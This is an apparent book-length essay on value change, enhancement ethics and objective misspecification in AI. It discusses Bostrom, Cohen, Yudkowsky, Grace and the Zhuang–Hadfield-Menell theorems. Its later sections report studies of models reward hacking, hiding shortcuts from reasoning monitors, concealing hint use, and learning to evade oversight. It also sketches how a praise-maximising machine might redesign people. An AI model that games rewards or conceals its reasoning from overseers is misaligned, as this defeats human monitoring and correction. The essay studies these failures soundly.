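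Parents who want a violinist could hire a teacher or, in Habermas's imagined future, pick suitable genes. A girl of sixteen can reject the lessons and tell her parents why, because upbringing works through reasons that she can dispute later, even if she was too young to follow them at the time. She can't dispute a genetic programme in this way, and Habermas calls it "a mute and, in a sense, unanswerable fact". He also thinks it would create a new kind of inequality, because children normally grow out of their dependence on their parents, whereas a designed person can never change places with the designer. Treatment is an exception because a doctor who prevents a severe hereditary disease can reasonably presume that the future person would have agreed.

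Bostrom replies that the girl has as much choice as she would have had with genes dealt by chance, and possibly more, since health and talent open more paths than they close. He recalls that people in the 1970s predicted severe psychological damage in children who learned they came from a test tube, and that the predictions were entirely false. Habermas half anticipates this, and asks why designed people shouldn't get used to the idea and say "so what?". Habermas's case is stronger when it rests on equality than on how people will feel. Even then, some kinds of upbringing may be as hard to undo as a gene, such as six hours of violin practice a day from the age of four.

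Contentment makes Habermas's position harder to defend. He grants that the girl will feel no alienation if she loves the violin and adopts her parents' ambition as her own, but he worries that nobody can guarantee this harmony in advance. Designers who could give her the love of the violin along with the talent could guarantee it, and so would remove the conflict by interfering more. They could also presume her consent without risk of error, because they would have arranged it. Habermas can avoid this problem only by requiring consent that doesn't depend on the design, meaning consent that almost anyone would give, whatever character they turned out to have. He comes close to this when he limits permissible interventions to preventing extreme and very general evils.

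### Cohen and the price of replacement

G. A. Cohen, a socialist philosopher at Oxford, had an objection that applies no matter who makes the change or how. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. He thinks people can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to them, and not just for how much value it has. He adds that people should accept some things as given. In one of his examples, someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one has treated it as a mere container for beauty.

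Bader (2013), in a review of Cohen's *Finding Oneself in the Other*, turns the idea into a rule. Let *x* be the value of the existing thing, *y* the value of its replacement and Δ(*x*) the extra weight the existing thing gets for being the one that is here. Replacement is justified only if

*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*)

Suppose the present human way of life is worth 10, and Cohen's bias gives it an extra weight of 3. A redesigned life worth 12 doesn't justify the change, but one worth 14 does. The bias therefore allows replacement if the gain is large enough. Cohen accepts that it is "an expensive taste", because conservatives give up value to keep valuable things. Somebody who expects machines to make life enormously better can share his bias and still favour the change.

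Bader then finds that, oddly, the extra weight can give people reason to keep a life they were wrong to choose. Suppose they wrongly choose the life worth 12. Because it now exists, it gets an extra weight of its own. If that is also 3, the life counts for 15, which is more than the 14 they should have chosen, so they should now keep it. Anyone who opposed a redesign on Cohen's grounds would have to defend the redesigned people on the same grounds as soon as they existed. Nebel makes a similar complaint about All Souls, the Oxford college where Cohen was a fellow. If it became a Christian rock record label, Cohen would surely want the change reversed, yet his principle would give him a reason to keep the label.

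Nebel prefers to say that some things are worth caring about for their own sake, and that there is reason to preserve them when continuing to exist is good *for them*. This explains very well why a happier replacement doesn't make up for a woman's death, but it works less well for humanity as a whole. Nebel also holds that existing can't be better for anything than never having existed. So if everyone alive today lives out a full life and only their grandchildren are different, there is no victim under his principle. The same applies to friendships, since ending one is bad for it, but it can't be worse off for never having begun.

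Other ways of explaining Cohen's intuition leave the same gap. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases it on people becoming attached to the things in their lives and finding it painful to break those attachments. People who arrive after the change have no such attachments to break. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, notes that a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as valuable in itself. That may be right about cathedrals, but if history is one good among others, a big enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it.

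The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* is blunter. It treats the whole principle as a theoretical version of a familiar human error, the tendency to prefer whatever is already there.

### Testing the attachment to grief

That error is common. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had reliable service and others much less reliable but cheaper service. Each group chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2% chose what they already had and 5.7% chose what the other group had. Of those with less reliable service, 58.3% chose what they had and 5.8% chose the reliable service. It is hard to believe that so many people happened to have the arrangement that suited them best.

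Bostrom and Ord therefore propose that anyone who thinks it would be bad to change some human trait should ask whether changing it in the opposite direction would also be bad. If it would, the current level must be a *local optimum*, better than the levels just above and below it. Very few points on a scale are like that, so a person who believes the trait is at one needs to explain why. If they can't, their belief is probably due to status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord apply this check to intelligence and conclude that the case for raising it is much stronger than people realise.

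Grief is a harder case, because it hurts and many people would still refuse to be without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that widows take twelve months on average to enjoy an ordinary day again, and that a safe pill would shorten this to eleven. Many people would find the pill distasteful and say that mourning shouldn't be rushed. But hardly anybody would want a pill that lengthened it to thirteen months either, which raises the question of why twelve should be exactly right.

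Bostrom and Ord consider four kinds of answer. One is that evolution has already found the best level of grief. But evolution favours whatever spreads genes, and grief evolved in a world where parents often buried their children, so there is little reason to expect it to suit a modern widow. Another is that changing over would be disruptive. The disruption would be real but temporary. Families would have to rethink their mourning customs, and a widow who took the pill might fall out with a sister-in-law who thought she had recovered too soon.

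A more serious risk is that a pill for grief might also weaken love, because both may depend on the same attachment. If so, that would be an excellent reason to leave grief alone, but this is a claim about the brain that a trial could test. Recovering from grief a month early would not turn anyone into somebody else, so it avoids the last objection, that a person changed too much becomes a different person and the original gains nothing from the new one's better life.

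Bostrom and Ord's second version, the double reversal test, deals with several of these answers at once. Suppose a chemical gets into a town's water and lengthens the average widow's grief to thirteen months. Doctors have a treatment that permanently shortens it by a month, back to twelve, and most people would surely accept it. Years later the chemical disappears, and if nobody does anything, the average will fall to eleven. If it seems absurd to put the chemical back to prevent this, eleven months can't be so bad, and there is a strong case for offering the treatment in a town whose water was always clean.

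A defender of grief might accept this implication and say the town should find a gentler way back to twelve months. Bostrom and Ord allow this kind of answer about height. If everyone has just the right amount of something, it makes sense to correct a drift in either direction. But the defender then needs a reason to think twelve months is the right amount, which was the original question.

I think most mourners would say the best reason for keeping grief is that it is a response to something. A widow who grieves is recognising who has died, so her grief can be too little for the loss as well as too much. This doesn't show that twelve months of grief are better than eleven, but it explains why someone might accept eleven, ten and perhaps six, and still refuse a pill that let her feel nothing the next morning. The test is also least definite for changes like abolishing grief. Bostrom and Ord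 accept that a wide stretch of a scale is much more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one, so it would be no great coincidence if no grief and two years of it were both worse than something in between.

Nebel offers another defence in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, arguing that a bias towards existing things of value can be perfectly rational. This defence fits the widow's attachment to her husband better than it fits the length of her mourning. The test is also limited when the trait affects how people judge. A more intelligent person can still tell whether intelligence was worth having, but a pill that abolished grief might also remove any regret at its absence.

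### People who like what they have become

Aldous Huxley's 1932 novel *Brave New World* is the best-known picture of people who are content despite what they have lost. The state grows embryos in bottles, sorts them into castes, trains children in their sleep to like their caste, and hands out a pleasant drug called soma. Kass takes the novel as a forecast. He writes that once people master their own nature, "Promethean man will become a contented cow".

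Bostrom considers the forecast unsupported, and says that Huxley's characters are the opposite of enhanced, because the state has stunted their minds and conditioned them not to want independence. He separates dignity as moral status, a right to basic respect, from dignity as excellence. Huxley's characters have very little excellence, in his view, while people with greater powers than ours might have more of it than we do. To prevent a Brave New World, he would defend individuals' freedom to decide for themselves against anyone who wants to impose one answer from above. He is one of the best-known advocates of human enhancement, but he judges the characters by what they are able to think, feel and do, and doesn't accept their happiness as proof that they are doing well.

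Huxley's characters are dim and oppressed, which makes it easy to judge that they have lost something. For a harder case, suppose that over three generations a town takes up a treatment that removes grief entirely, and with it the kind of love in which the loved one cannot be replaced. The townspeople, whom we can call the unattached, are clever, healthy and kind. They enjoy company, and any pleasant companion will do. They know exactly what the treatment did and are glad of it. When they read old love letters, they feel roughly what people now feel when they read accounts of smallpox.

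A *hedonist* holds that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. By this standard, the unattached are better off if the misery they have avoided outweighs the joy they have missed. A machine told to maximise happiness might reach the same conclusion.

The usual objection comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes in your brain. Inside, you would believe it was real. Nozick thought most people would refuse, because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it. If they are right to refuse, something other than experience matters.

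However, status quo bias may partly explain the refusal to enter the machine. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students whether, if they learned that they were already in the machine, they would go back to a real life they knew nothing about. Nearly half chose to stay. The experience machine is also an imperfect comparison for the unattached, because nobody has deceived them. Their companions are real people, and only the closeness is gone.

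On a *desire theory*, a life goes well when the person gets what she wants, as the unattached do. But on the simplest version of the theory, you can always improve someone's life either by giving her what she wants or by getting her to want what she has, and the second is often easier. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster examined this problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster calls the fox's new preference adaptive. It forms without his noticing, to spare him frustration, and would probably vanish if he could reach the grapes. Elster contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics did, and with learning from experience. Someone who moves to the country and learns to love it by living there should still see its merits after moving back to the city. If she just prefers wherever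 she is living, her preference is adaptive.

Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) gives a more troubling example. Women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh, India, were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about this. Later they petitioned local officials for water, electricity and a health visitor. The programme had given them desires that nobody had yet satisfied, but it would be strange to say that this had made their lives worse.

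One repair is to count only the desires a person would have if she were well informed. That works for the village, where people complained once they had information and some company. It doesn't work for the unattached, who already know all about love and aren't interested. They also don't fit Elster's description of the fox, since they never wanted the grapes. Their grandparents were the ones who gave up a wish, and the grandchildren live with the results.

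An *objective-list theorist* holds that some things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Nussbaum's list of central human capabilities includes emotional attachment, play and control over one's surroundings. She cares whether people *can* have these things, and leaves them free to decline. The unattached can't have emotional attachment, so by her account they are missing something, however cheerful they are.

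| | Someone in the experience machine | A malnourished villager who doesn't complain | The unattached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonism | Better off, if the experiences are pleasanter | Badly off only as far as she suffers | Better off, if they avoid more grief than they miss joy |
| Actual desires | Badly off if she wanted a real life | Lacks nothing she wants | Well off |
| Informed desires | Badly off if she would leave on learning the truth | Badly off, since she would want more | Well off, since they already know |
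| Objective list | Lacks real friends and achievements | Badly off | Lack close attachment, whatever else they gain |

Only the objective list theory firmly implies that the unattached have lost something. It also has the most obvious weakness, because someone has to decide what goes on the list, and contemporary philosophers tend to include what they themselves like. Some theorists compromise by saying that a good on the list benefits a person only if she also cares about it. On that view, close friendship would not benefit the unattached as they are now, and forcing it on them would be cruel and useless. Their lives could still be poorer than the ones they might have been able to lead if their grandparents had acted differently.

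### Whose standard decides

An old woman who refused the treatment may say that the town has lost the best thing in life, while her grandson says it has got rid of a disease. They judge the change by different values, and a vote would only show how many people had taken the treatment.

How to judge their disagreement depends on what values are. A *moral realist* thinks there is a fact about whether something was lost, and that the grandmother or her grandson may be wrong about it. Their approval or disapproval is only evidence. His approval is poor evidence, because the treatment would have produced it whether or not love was worth having. Her disapproval is imperfect evidence too, since evolution and her upbringing may have produced it in much the same way. A *subjectivist* thinks there is a loss by her standards and none by his, and no further fact about who is right. Subjectivism doesn't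 require neutrality, though, because a person deciding today whether to offer the treatment can only decide by using her own values.

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill held that the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by nearly everyone who has experienced both. By that test, the judges would be people who had the treatment as adults. They remember having been in love, but the treatment has changed them so that they can no longer feel what was good about it. People whose treatment had worn off would be better judges, if it ever does wear off.

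There is a powerful argument against giving present values any special authority. Nobody chose them. They came from natural selection, conquest, religion and the accidents of childhood, and some future people will have formed theirs more carefully. Earlier generations would have been appalled by much of modern life, including things that nearly everyone now regards as progress, such as women voting and couples of different races marrying. If those generations could have fixed their values permanently, they would have called it preventing value loss. Bostrom makes a related point about capacities when he says that a hunter-gatherer might already think us "posthuman", though reading, cities and telephones haven't made us generally unworthy. And if existing things deserve protection, people with different values will deserve it too once they exist.

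This does show that values gain no authority from being current, but they gain none from being later either. A later generation's approval of its own values counts for as little as an earlier generation's. The examples of progress also came about through public argument and protest rather than manipulation. Women who wanted the vote argued, marched and went to prison for it, and most of their opponents were eventually persuaded or outvoted by people who had heard both sides. If a drug had made the whole of Britain favour women's suffrage overnight in 1900, the result would have been just, but the new opinion would have been no evidence of that, because the same drug could just as easily have turned everyone against it.

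### Telling a change of mind from an imposed one

That suggests we can judge a change in values without first agreeing on which values are right, by asking whether the process behind it would have led to different values if there had been good reasons for them. Argument and experience can respond to good reasons, though unreliably. A treatment that produces approval along with the change cannot, so the approval has to come from a source the treatment didn't affect.

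In one version of the town, the council adds the treatment to the reservoir, and a year later 98% of residents support the decision. In another, each adult decides for herself after she has had the chance to talk to people who took the treatment, people who refused it, and people who took it and then stopped. If she takes it and later stops, her capacity for attachment comes back within a few months. A fair number of those who stop decide to start again. Their decision is much stronger evidence than the 98% support, because they made it when they could feel what they were giving up. Habermas would also approve of the second town's openness to argument, and Bostrom would approve of its freedom from a single imposed answer.

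It also matters who causes the change and why. If the council wanted a more placid electorate, residents could reasonably complain even if they liked the outcome. A useful check is whether they would still endorse their new values after learning exactly how they got them, though sufficiently thorough designers could arrange that too. AI systems that shift their users' preferences raise the same questions on a much smaller scale.

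None of these conditions is strictly necessary. People fall in love, convert to religions and become parents, and often come out with values that no argument gave them. Such changes seem acceptable because the person can still look back, find fault and sometimes leave. Children are a more difficult exception, since they never consent to their first values and parents can't avoid giving them some. Even so, raising a daughter in a faith is very different from making her incapable of doubting it. The second town would have to decide whether to treat children, and to be consistent with the rest of its practice, it would wait until they are old enough to know what attachment is like.

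A legitimate change may still be a loss. If every adult in the second town chose the treatment understanding what it would do, nobody would have wronged them, but an objective-list theorist would still say that they had given up one of the best things in life. An imposed change can also be a gain, as when parents make a boy learn to read. So the contentment of redesigned people doesn't settle whether the change was legitimate or whether it was a loss, and it is evidence only if they could have turned out discontented.

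## What happens to whatever an objective leaves out

Premise 4 predicts that powerful systems will remove or alter whatever is inefficient and unprotected. Something people value is most obviously unprotected when the objective omits it. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and he starved because he had forgotten about food. The best-known argument that much of what people value could be lost this way is *Value is Fragile*, a 2009 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI. Two computer scientists at Berkeley later proved that, under certain assumptions, something like this has to happen.

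### A future that lacks only boredom

Yudkowsky claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by something that has inherited human morals in detail, along with the standards people use to revise them.

1. Valuable things come about because something that values them acts to produce them.
2. Most possible minds do not share human values, and becoming more intelligent would not give them those values.
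3. Human value has several parts, and losing certain single parts would make the rest nearly worthless.
4. So if a system that lacked one of those parts controlled the future, it would produce almost nothing of value, however well it did on everything else.

His main example is a mind that has almost every human value except boredom, by which he means the desire not to repeat the same thing over and over. The mind finds the best experience it can and replays it forever. Suppose that experience is an evening of good food and jokes with an old friend. By every standard the mind has, the ten-thousandth evening is as good as the first. Most people would say something had gone badly wrong, though they might struggle to find fault with any single evening.

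Yudkowsky describes two similar omissions. A mind might care about feeling that it had made a discovery or helped a friend, but not about whether it really had, and end up in its own version of Nozick's experience machine. Or an unconscious system might make real discoveries that nobody was there to enjoy, though he says he doesn't know whether this is possible. In *In Praise of Boredom* he puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of his list of human qualities, and says that losing any one of them would eliminate most of the future's expected value. He adds there that nobody would want to get bored with breathing. A designer who included a taste for new things would therefore also have to specify which things it applied to.

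Yudkowsky argues that the usefulness of boredom justifies only a limited amount of exploring, so an intelligent system might not develop the human kind for itself. Such a system would have to try some new things, or it would miss better options, but it could stop after a while. Someone who moves to a town with thirty restaurants, and cares only about how good each dinner is, should try a few until another is unlikely to turn up a better one, and then eat at the best one every night for the rest of her life. People keep wanting variety after that point because evolution gave them a taste for novelty itself, as it seems to have done with play.

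Others object that the argument is parochial, since a galaxy full of strange minds with their own pursuits might be splendid. Yudkowsky says he would welcome such a galaxy but expects something much duller, such as a universe full of paperclips, because the wish for a rich and surprising future is itself a human value that somebody has to act on. His reply is persuasive about a machine with one simple aim, but less so about successors with a long history of raising young and living in groups. Yudkowsky himself allows that an alien species might evolve sympathy, boredom and consciousness independently.

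The third premise has the least support. Yudkowsky gives only three vivid cases for it and says that a full defence would take most of what he had written on his blog.

### How complex, and how fragile?

The researcher Katja Grace questioned the argument in a 2019 post, *But exactly how complex and fragile*. She notes that in the usual examples, someone writes out human values by hand and leaves one out. People no longer teach computers about faces that way. A person describing a face might forget the nostrils, but a machine-learning system trained on photographs will produce faces that have them. Grace expects that a system that had learned what human flourishing looks like from many scenarios would come much closer to it than a handwritten list would. She thinks even the list might be quite good if a hundred people spent a hundred years on it.

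Language models have since strengthened her point about learning. When asked to describe a good life, they usually mention friends and variety without a hint, so a designer today is unlikely to leave boredom out of an objective by oversight. But a system can describe boredom accurately and still pursue an objective that ignores it.

Another difficulty, which a commenter raised under Grace's post, is that a system trying to maximise its score on a learned model of morality would find and exploit the model's mistakes. A learned model can describe ordinary cases very well and still be a bad thing to maximise. For example, a program that generates typical faces stays close to the photographs it learned from, but one that searches for the highest-scoring face will move away from them if that raises the score. In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune searched in this way for images that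 a leading image classifier would label with near certainty, and some of the results looked to people like television static.

Grace also doubts that any difference between the description and what is truly good would mean losing everything. In the standard examples, the description leaves something out completely, but a mind that cared about novelty a little less than people do might give them too many similar evenings rather than one evening repeated forever. People who make the argument also tend to assume that an AI takes over suddenly and keeps its values for good. If AI instead gains influence gradually, while people can still modify it, Grace thinks the result depends on how fast they correct it compared with how fast its influence grows. She points out that corporations and political contests already push in directions that few people want, and that law and social pressure push back.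 She finds this situation fairly alarming, but sees no obvious reason to think imperfectly aligned AI would be worse.

### A robot with half the list

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a mathematical model to show when leaving something out of an objective does a little damage and when it does a lot. In the model, a human cares about several *attributes* of the world, each represented by a number. Her *utility*, meaning how good the world is by her standards, goes up whenever any attribute goes up. Raising any attribute uses up some of a limited supply of resources, and each attribute has a minimum value.

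The human can't change the world herself, so she gives a robot an objective. She can describe only some of the attributes, and the robot's proxy depends on those alone. The robot then changes the world bit by bit until the proxy is as high as it can go. Within the model, the robot measures the listed attributes perfectly, never cheats and never misunderstands an instruction, and the only flaw in its objective is that it leaves some attributes out.

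Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure but well-being is extremely hard to measure, so they reward the system only for revenue and engagement. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, and their squares can total at most 100, so raising an attribute uses more of that total the higher the attribute already is.

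In this example, which uses invented starting numbers, the site begins at (2, 2, 6, 6) and no attribute can fall below zero. The robot raises the first two attributes equally and cuts the other two only when it has to.

| State | Total of squares | Proxy (first two attributes) | Utility (all four) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 2, 6, 6) | 80 | 4 | 16 |
| (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6) | 100 | 7.48 | 19.48 |
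| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74) | 100 | 12 | 19.48 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 100 | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 100 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the robot doesn't have to reduce any attribute, because the site has spare resources. After that it takes from diversity and well-being, which still raises utility until all four attributes reach 5, where utility peaks at 20. Beyond that point the robot harms users. By (7, 7, 1, 1) they are back where they started, and the last 0.14 increase in the proxy lowers their utility by another 1.86. Someone watching only the proxy would see it rise throughout and couldn't tell that utility had peaked.

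By Theorem 1, if the robot's changes settle into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its floor. Suppose the robot had finished while well-being was still above its floor. Lowering well-being slightly would free some resources, since every attribute uses some, and the robot could use them to increase advertising revenue, which would raise the proxy. By assumption, the robot continues until it reaches the highest score, so it can't have finished. The same reasoning applies to every other attribute missing from the proxy.

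Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this unsurprising and add that the final state need not be a bad one. Whether it is bad depends partly on the floors. If a law required every care home to give each resident twenty minutes of conversation a day, a home managed to maximize meals per hour would provide exactly twenty minutes, which might be decent. The protections in premise 4 work like floors in this model. The result also depends on how good things were at the start. A site that started at (2, 2, 4, 4), with a utility of 12, would end up better off at 14.14, even with no diversity or well-being left.

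### Sums and products

The same numbers help explain the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Grace. If the designers list all four attributes, the robot delivers a utility of 20. If they forget one, the robot raises the other three to 5.77 each and lets the forgotten one fall to zero, for a utility of 17.3. That is about 13% less, so Grace's suspicion that a near miss would keep most of the value looks right.

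Now suppose utility is the four attributes multiplied together. The complete list gives 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625. Forgetting one attribute gives zero, however high the others go. Yudkowsky's boredom example implies that value is sometimes like this, with good food and good jokes counting for almost nothing once every evening is the same. Ordinary life has cases of both kinds. A flat is slightly worse without a balcony, but a conversation loses nearly all its value if nobody is listening.

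Even when utility is the product of the attributes, omitting one from the objective doesn't reduce utility to zero unless that attribute falls to zero. If its floor is 1 instead, the other three attributes settle at about 5.74 and utility is about 190, roughly 30% of the best possible. So Yudkowsky and Grace could both be right, he that losing one part of human value entirely would be ruinous and she that including a little of it would save a great deal.

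### How bad it can get

In that example the floor at zero limits the damage. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which lower floors can make the outcome as bad as you like. For every level of utility *u*, the set of possible states worth at least *u* must be *compact*, which here means that it includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell loosely describe this as a world where going too far in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable.

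When the condition holds, it doesn't matter which attributes the designers reward, so long as they leave out at least one. For any *u*, optimisation will push utility below *u* if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The proof starts with the acceptable states, those worth at least *u*. Because the set of these states is compact, one of them has the highest proxy score. If the floor is low enough, the robot can raise the score further from there by cutting an omitted attribute and increasing a rewarded one. No acceptable state scores that high, so the new state is unacceptable. A robot that always reaches the highest score therefore ends up in an unacceptable state.

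The condition fails if attributes trade against each other at a fixed rate. If a man always valued one meal as much as ten minutes of conversation, however many meals he had eaten, and the two always took his carer the same effort, she could take away any amount of conversation and make it up to him in meals. Hardly anyone is like this, because the tenth dinner of the day is worth much less than the first. The condition tends to hold when each extra amount of a thing brings less benefit than the last or is harder to provide.

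A second example, also with invented numbers, shows how lopsided the trade can become. Utility is still the sum of four attributes, but the attributes can now be negative, and their exponentials can add up to at most 4. The robot starts in the best possible state, (0, 0, 0, 0), which has a utility of 0. Its proxy is the sum of the first two attributes.

| Floor of the two ignored attributes | Each rewarded attribute | Proxy | Utility |
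| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.490 | 0.980 | −1.02 |
| −5 | 0.690 | 1.380 | −8.62 |
| −10 | 0.693 | 1.386 | −18.61 |
| −20 | 0.693 | 1.386 | −38.61 |

Lowering the floor from −5 to −10 raises the proxy by about 0.007 and reduces utility by about 10. The proxy always stays below 1.387, but utility can fall without limit. Cutting an ignored attribute from 0 to −1 frees 0.63 of the 4 units of resources, whereas cutting it from −5 to −6 frees only about 0.004. The robot still makes the second cut because its objective includes even that small gain but not the loss of utility.

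### What the theorems take for granted

Both theorems apply only if every attribute uses resources that the robot could use for something else, and some good things don't seem to. A carer can call a resident by the name he likes while she serves his lunch. Stopping would free no resources, so the proof of Theorem 1 fails in this case. The robot has no reason to drop the habit or to keep it, and might lose it by accident while changing something else.

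An objective can also leave out things that help to produce what it rewards. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) gives the example of scientific forestry in eighteenth-century Germany, which James Scott described in *Seeing Like a State*. To produce timber, foresters planted trees at exact intervals and cleared the undergrowth. Timber production and revenue rose, and the method became the world standard for a century. But the fruit, mushrooms, game and birds disappeared along with the undergrowth. Over several generations, the soil deteriorated and the trees became more vulnerable to storms and disease.

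A more far-sighted optimiser would have kept whatever the timber needed, so being useful gives some protection, but only to the useful part and only until there is a cheaper substitute. When the forests began to die, foresters brought in fertiliser and insecticide and reintroduced birds and insects. These replaced some of what the trees had lost, but people who cared only about timber still had no reason to bring back the mushrooms.

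The assumption about resources also becomes more realistic as optimising systems become more capable. Using a man's name may take no resources, but keeping him alive takes food, heat and space. A system with another use for every unit of energy would gain by cutting almost anything people value.

A capable system might also create more resources, which could make up for what its objective neglects, but only if more of one thing compensates for having none of another. If technology raised the limit in the website example from 100 to 400, the robot would finish at (14.1, 14.1, 0, 0), with a utility of 28.3, well above the previous maximum of 20. If utility were a product, it would still be zero.

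The model also assumes that more of every attribute is better. Schmer-Galunder thinks this is false of many human values, which have what Aristotle called a proper measure. Courage means responding appropriately to real danger, and a soldier who takes every possible risk is reckless. Justice requires people to put competing claims in the right order, which they can't do by maximising any single principle. If she is right, an objective that leaves nothing out can still do harm because the system will overshoot, as when a carer told to maximise conversation keeps talking to a man who wants a nap.

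An objective can also set a target instead of always rewarding more. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, and a designer could score conversation by how close it comes to twenty-five minutes. But the right length depends on the resident, his mood and what the hospital told him that morning, so the objective would have to contain much of a good carer's judgement. Grace would probably say that a machine could learn that judgement too.

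Schmer-Galunder's better example is the gift, which she takes from the French sociologist Marcel Mauss. People are supposed to return gifts, but only after some time. If you hand a friend the cash value of a birthday present as soon as you unwrap it, you turn the present into a purchase. The delay is pure waste if you measure gifts exchanged per hour, but the exchange loses its meaning without it.

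She also argues that optimisation undermines relationships and care because part of their value depends on nobody optimising for them. She says that a friendship someone pursues for its social usefulness is no longer a friendship. This is convincing when the friends themselves do the optimising, but much less so when someone else does. A town could retime its buses so that old friends can visit each other more easily, and no friendship would suffer.

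Complete optimisation may be the least realistic of the assumptions. In the website example, everything the robot does is beneficial until it has made nearly 60% of its eventual gain in the proxy. In the example with exponentials, a robot that ignored total improvements smaller than 0.01 wouldn't take the attributes from −5 to −10. Real organisations often stop early because the budget runs out or somebody complains. Stopping early keeps the proxy lower than it could be, and a more capable system would be interrupted less often. So a better optimiser can give worse results, and people can't tell from the proxy when that starts to happen. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that people can avoid the worst outcomes if they keep updating the objective and the robot doesn't change the world too quickly.

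### When the measure itself goes wrong

The robot in the model at least measured revenue and engagement correctly. In practice, pressure to raise a proxy often makes it less accurate. This is *Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Schmer-Galunder quotes its usual form: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen, all of which could affect an inspector who scores care homes. The home with the highest score may have been lucky as well as good. Quick lunches may be a sign of competent staff in most homes, but where lunches are quickest, residents may be being rushed. Good homes may tend to have fresh flowers in the hall, but buying flowers won't make a bad home good. Once managers know what the inspector counts, some will fake it.

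One of Google's training runs had a result much like buying the flowers. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of *reward hacking*, which means earning a reward through a shortcut the designers didn't intend. When training puts pressure on the written reasoning itself, a model can respond by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. Google analysed an existing training run to estimate the effect of this pressure, according to a passage from its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

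Over the course of training, this model used terms related to shortcuts 61% less often, while features of its solutions that are associated with shortcuts rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The problem had probably grown, though anyone judging by the vocabulary would have thought it had shrunk by more than half.

In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change. The run under pressure was small and wasn't part of any production model, and even at the end the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. Still, the result largely fits Theorem 1, since mentioning shortcuts apparently got in the way of a higher score and the model came to mention them less.

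Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a more extreme case. Researchers trained models on questions where a hint pointed to a wrong answer and the wrong answer earned the reward. The models learned to choose it more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings they disclosed using the hint in their written reasoning less than 2% of the time. The experiment shows how thoroughly a model can exploit a bad proxy, but not how common bad proxies are, because the researchers deliberately rewarded wrong answers.

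The evidence is mixed on whether such habits spread. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained models to game tasks where doing so caused minor harm, and successful gaming of tasks with serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. Training only on tasks without oversight also raised the rate at which models evaded oversight to game tasks from 23% to 50%. But all the tasks were artificial and similar in structure, which would make it easier for a habit to carry over. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, researchers trained two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a large set of coding tasks that could be gamed, to see whether they would learn anything more dangerous. They found no egregious misalignment. That is reassuring about malice, but an objective that leaves something out can do damage without malice,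 as Midas's wish did.

There is also evidence of improvement. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If the models' actions have improved as well as what they write, this is the kind of correction Grace hoped for. But failures are easier to catch in code, because developers can run a program and find that it doesn't work, whereas a care home that had stopped talking to its residents could pass every test its owners had thought to write.

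## Why a machine might redesign people

An optimising system would have reason to redesign people only if it needed something from them or had orders to look after them. A system whose objective leaves people out could gain by taking the land and energy they use, as the theorem on omitted attributes implies, but it would have no reason to change the people themselves. It would be in much the same position as a firm building a motorway, which may drive out the badgers along the route but won't try to breed better ones.

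Even then, redesigning people has to serve the machine's goal better than either leaving them as they are or replacing them. Suppose a machine's goal is to get praise, and it can use 1,000 units of energy a day (an invented figure) to do so.

| Source of praise | Energy each uses per day | Praise from each per day | Total praise per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People living as they please | 100 | 10 | 100 |
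| People bred to admire the machine | 20 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Loudspeakers playing recordings | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Suppose a machine is built to maximize praise. If recordings count toward that goal, it doesn't need people. If only praise from living humans counts, it does best by redesigning them. It leaves people alone only if praise has to come from someone who was free to withhold it. The machine therefore has reason to redesign people when its objective rules out substitutes for them but doesn't require them to stay as they are.

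### The hope that a curious machine would value people

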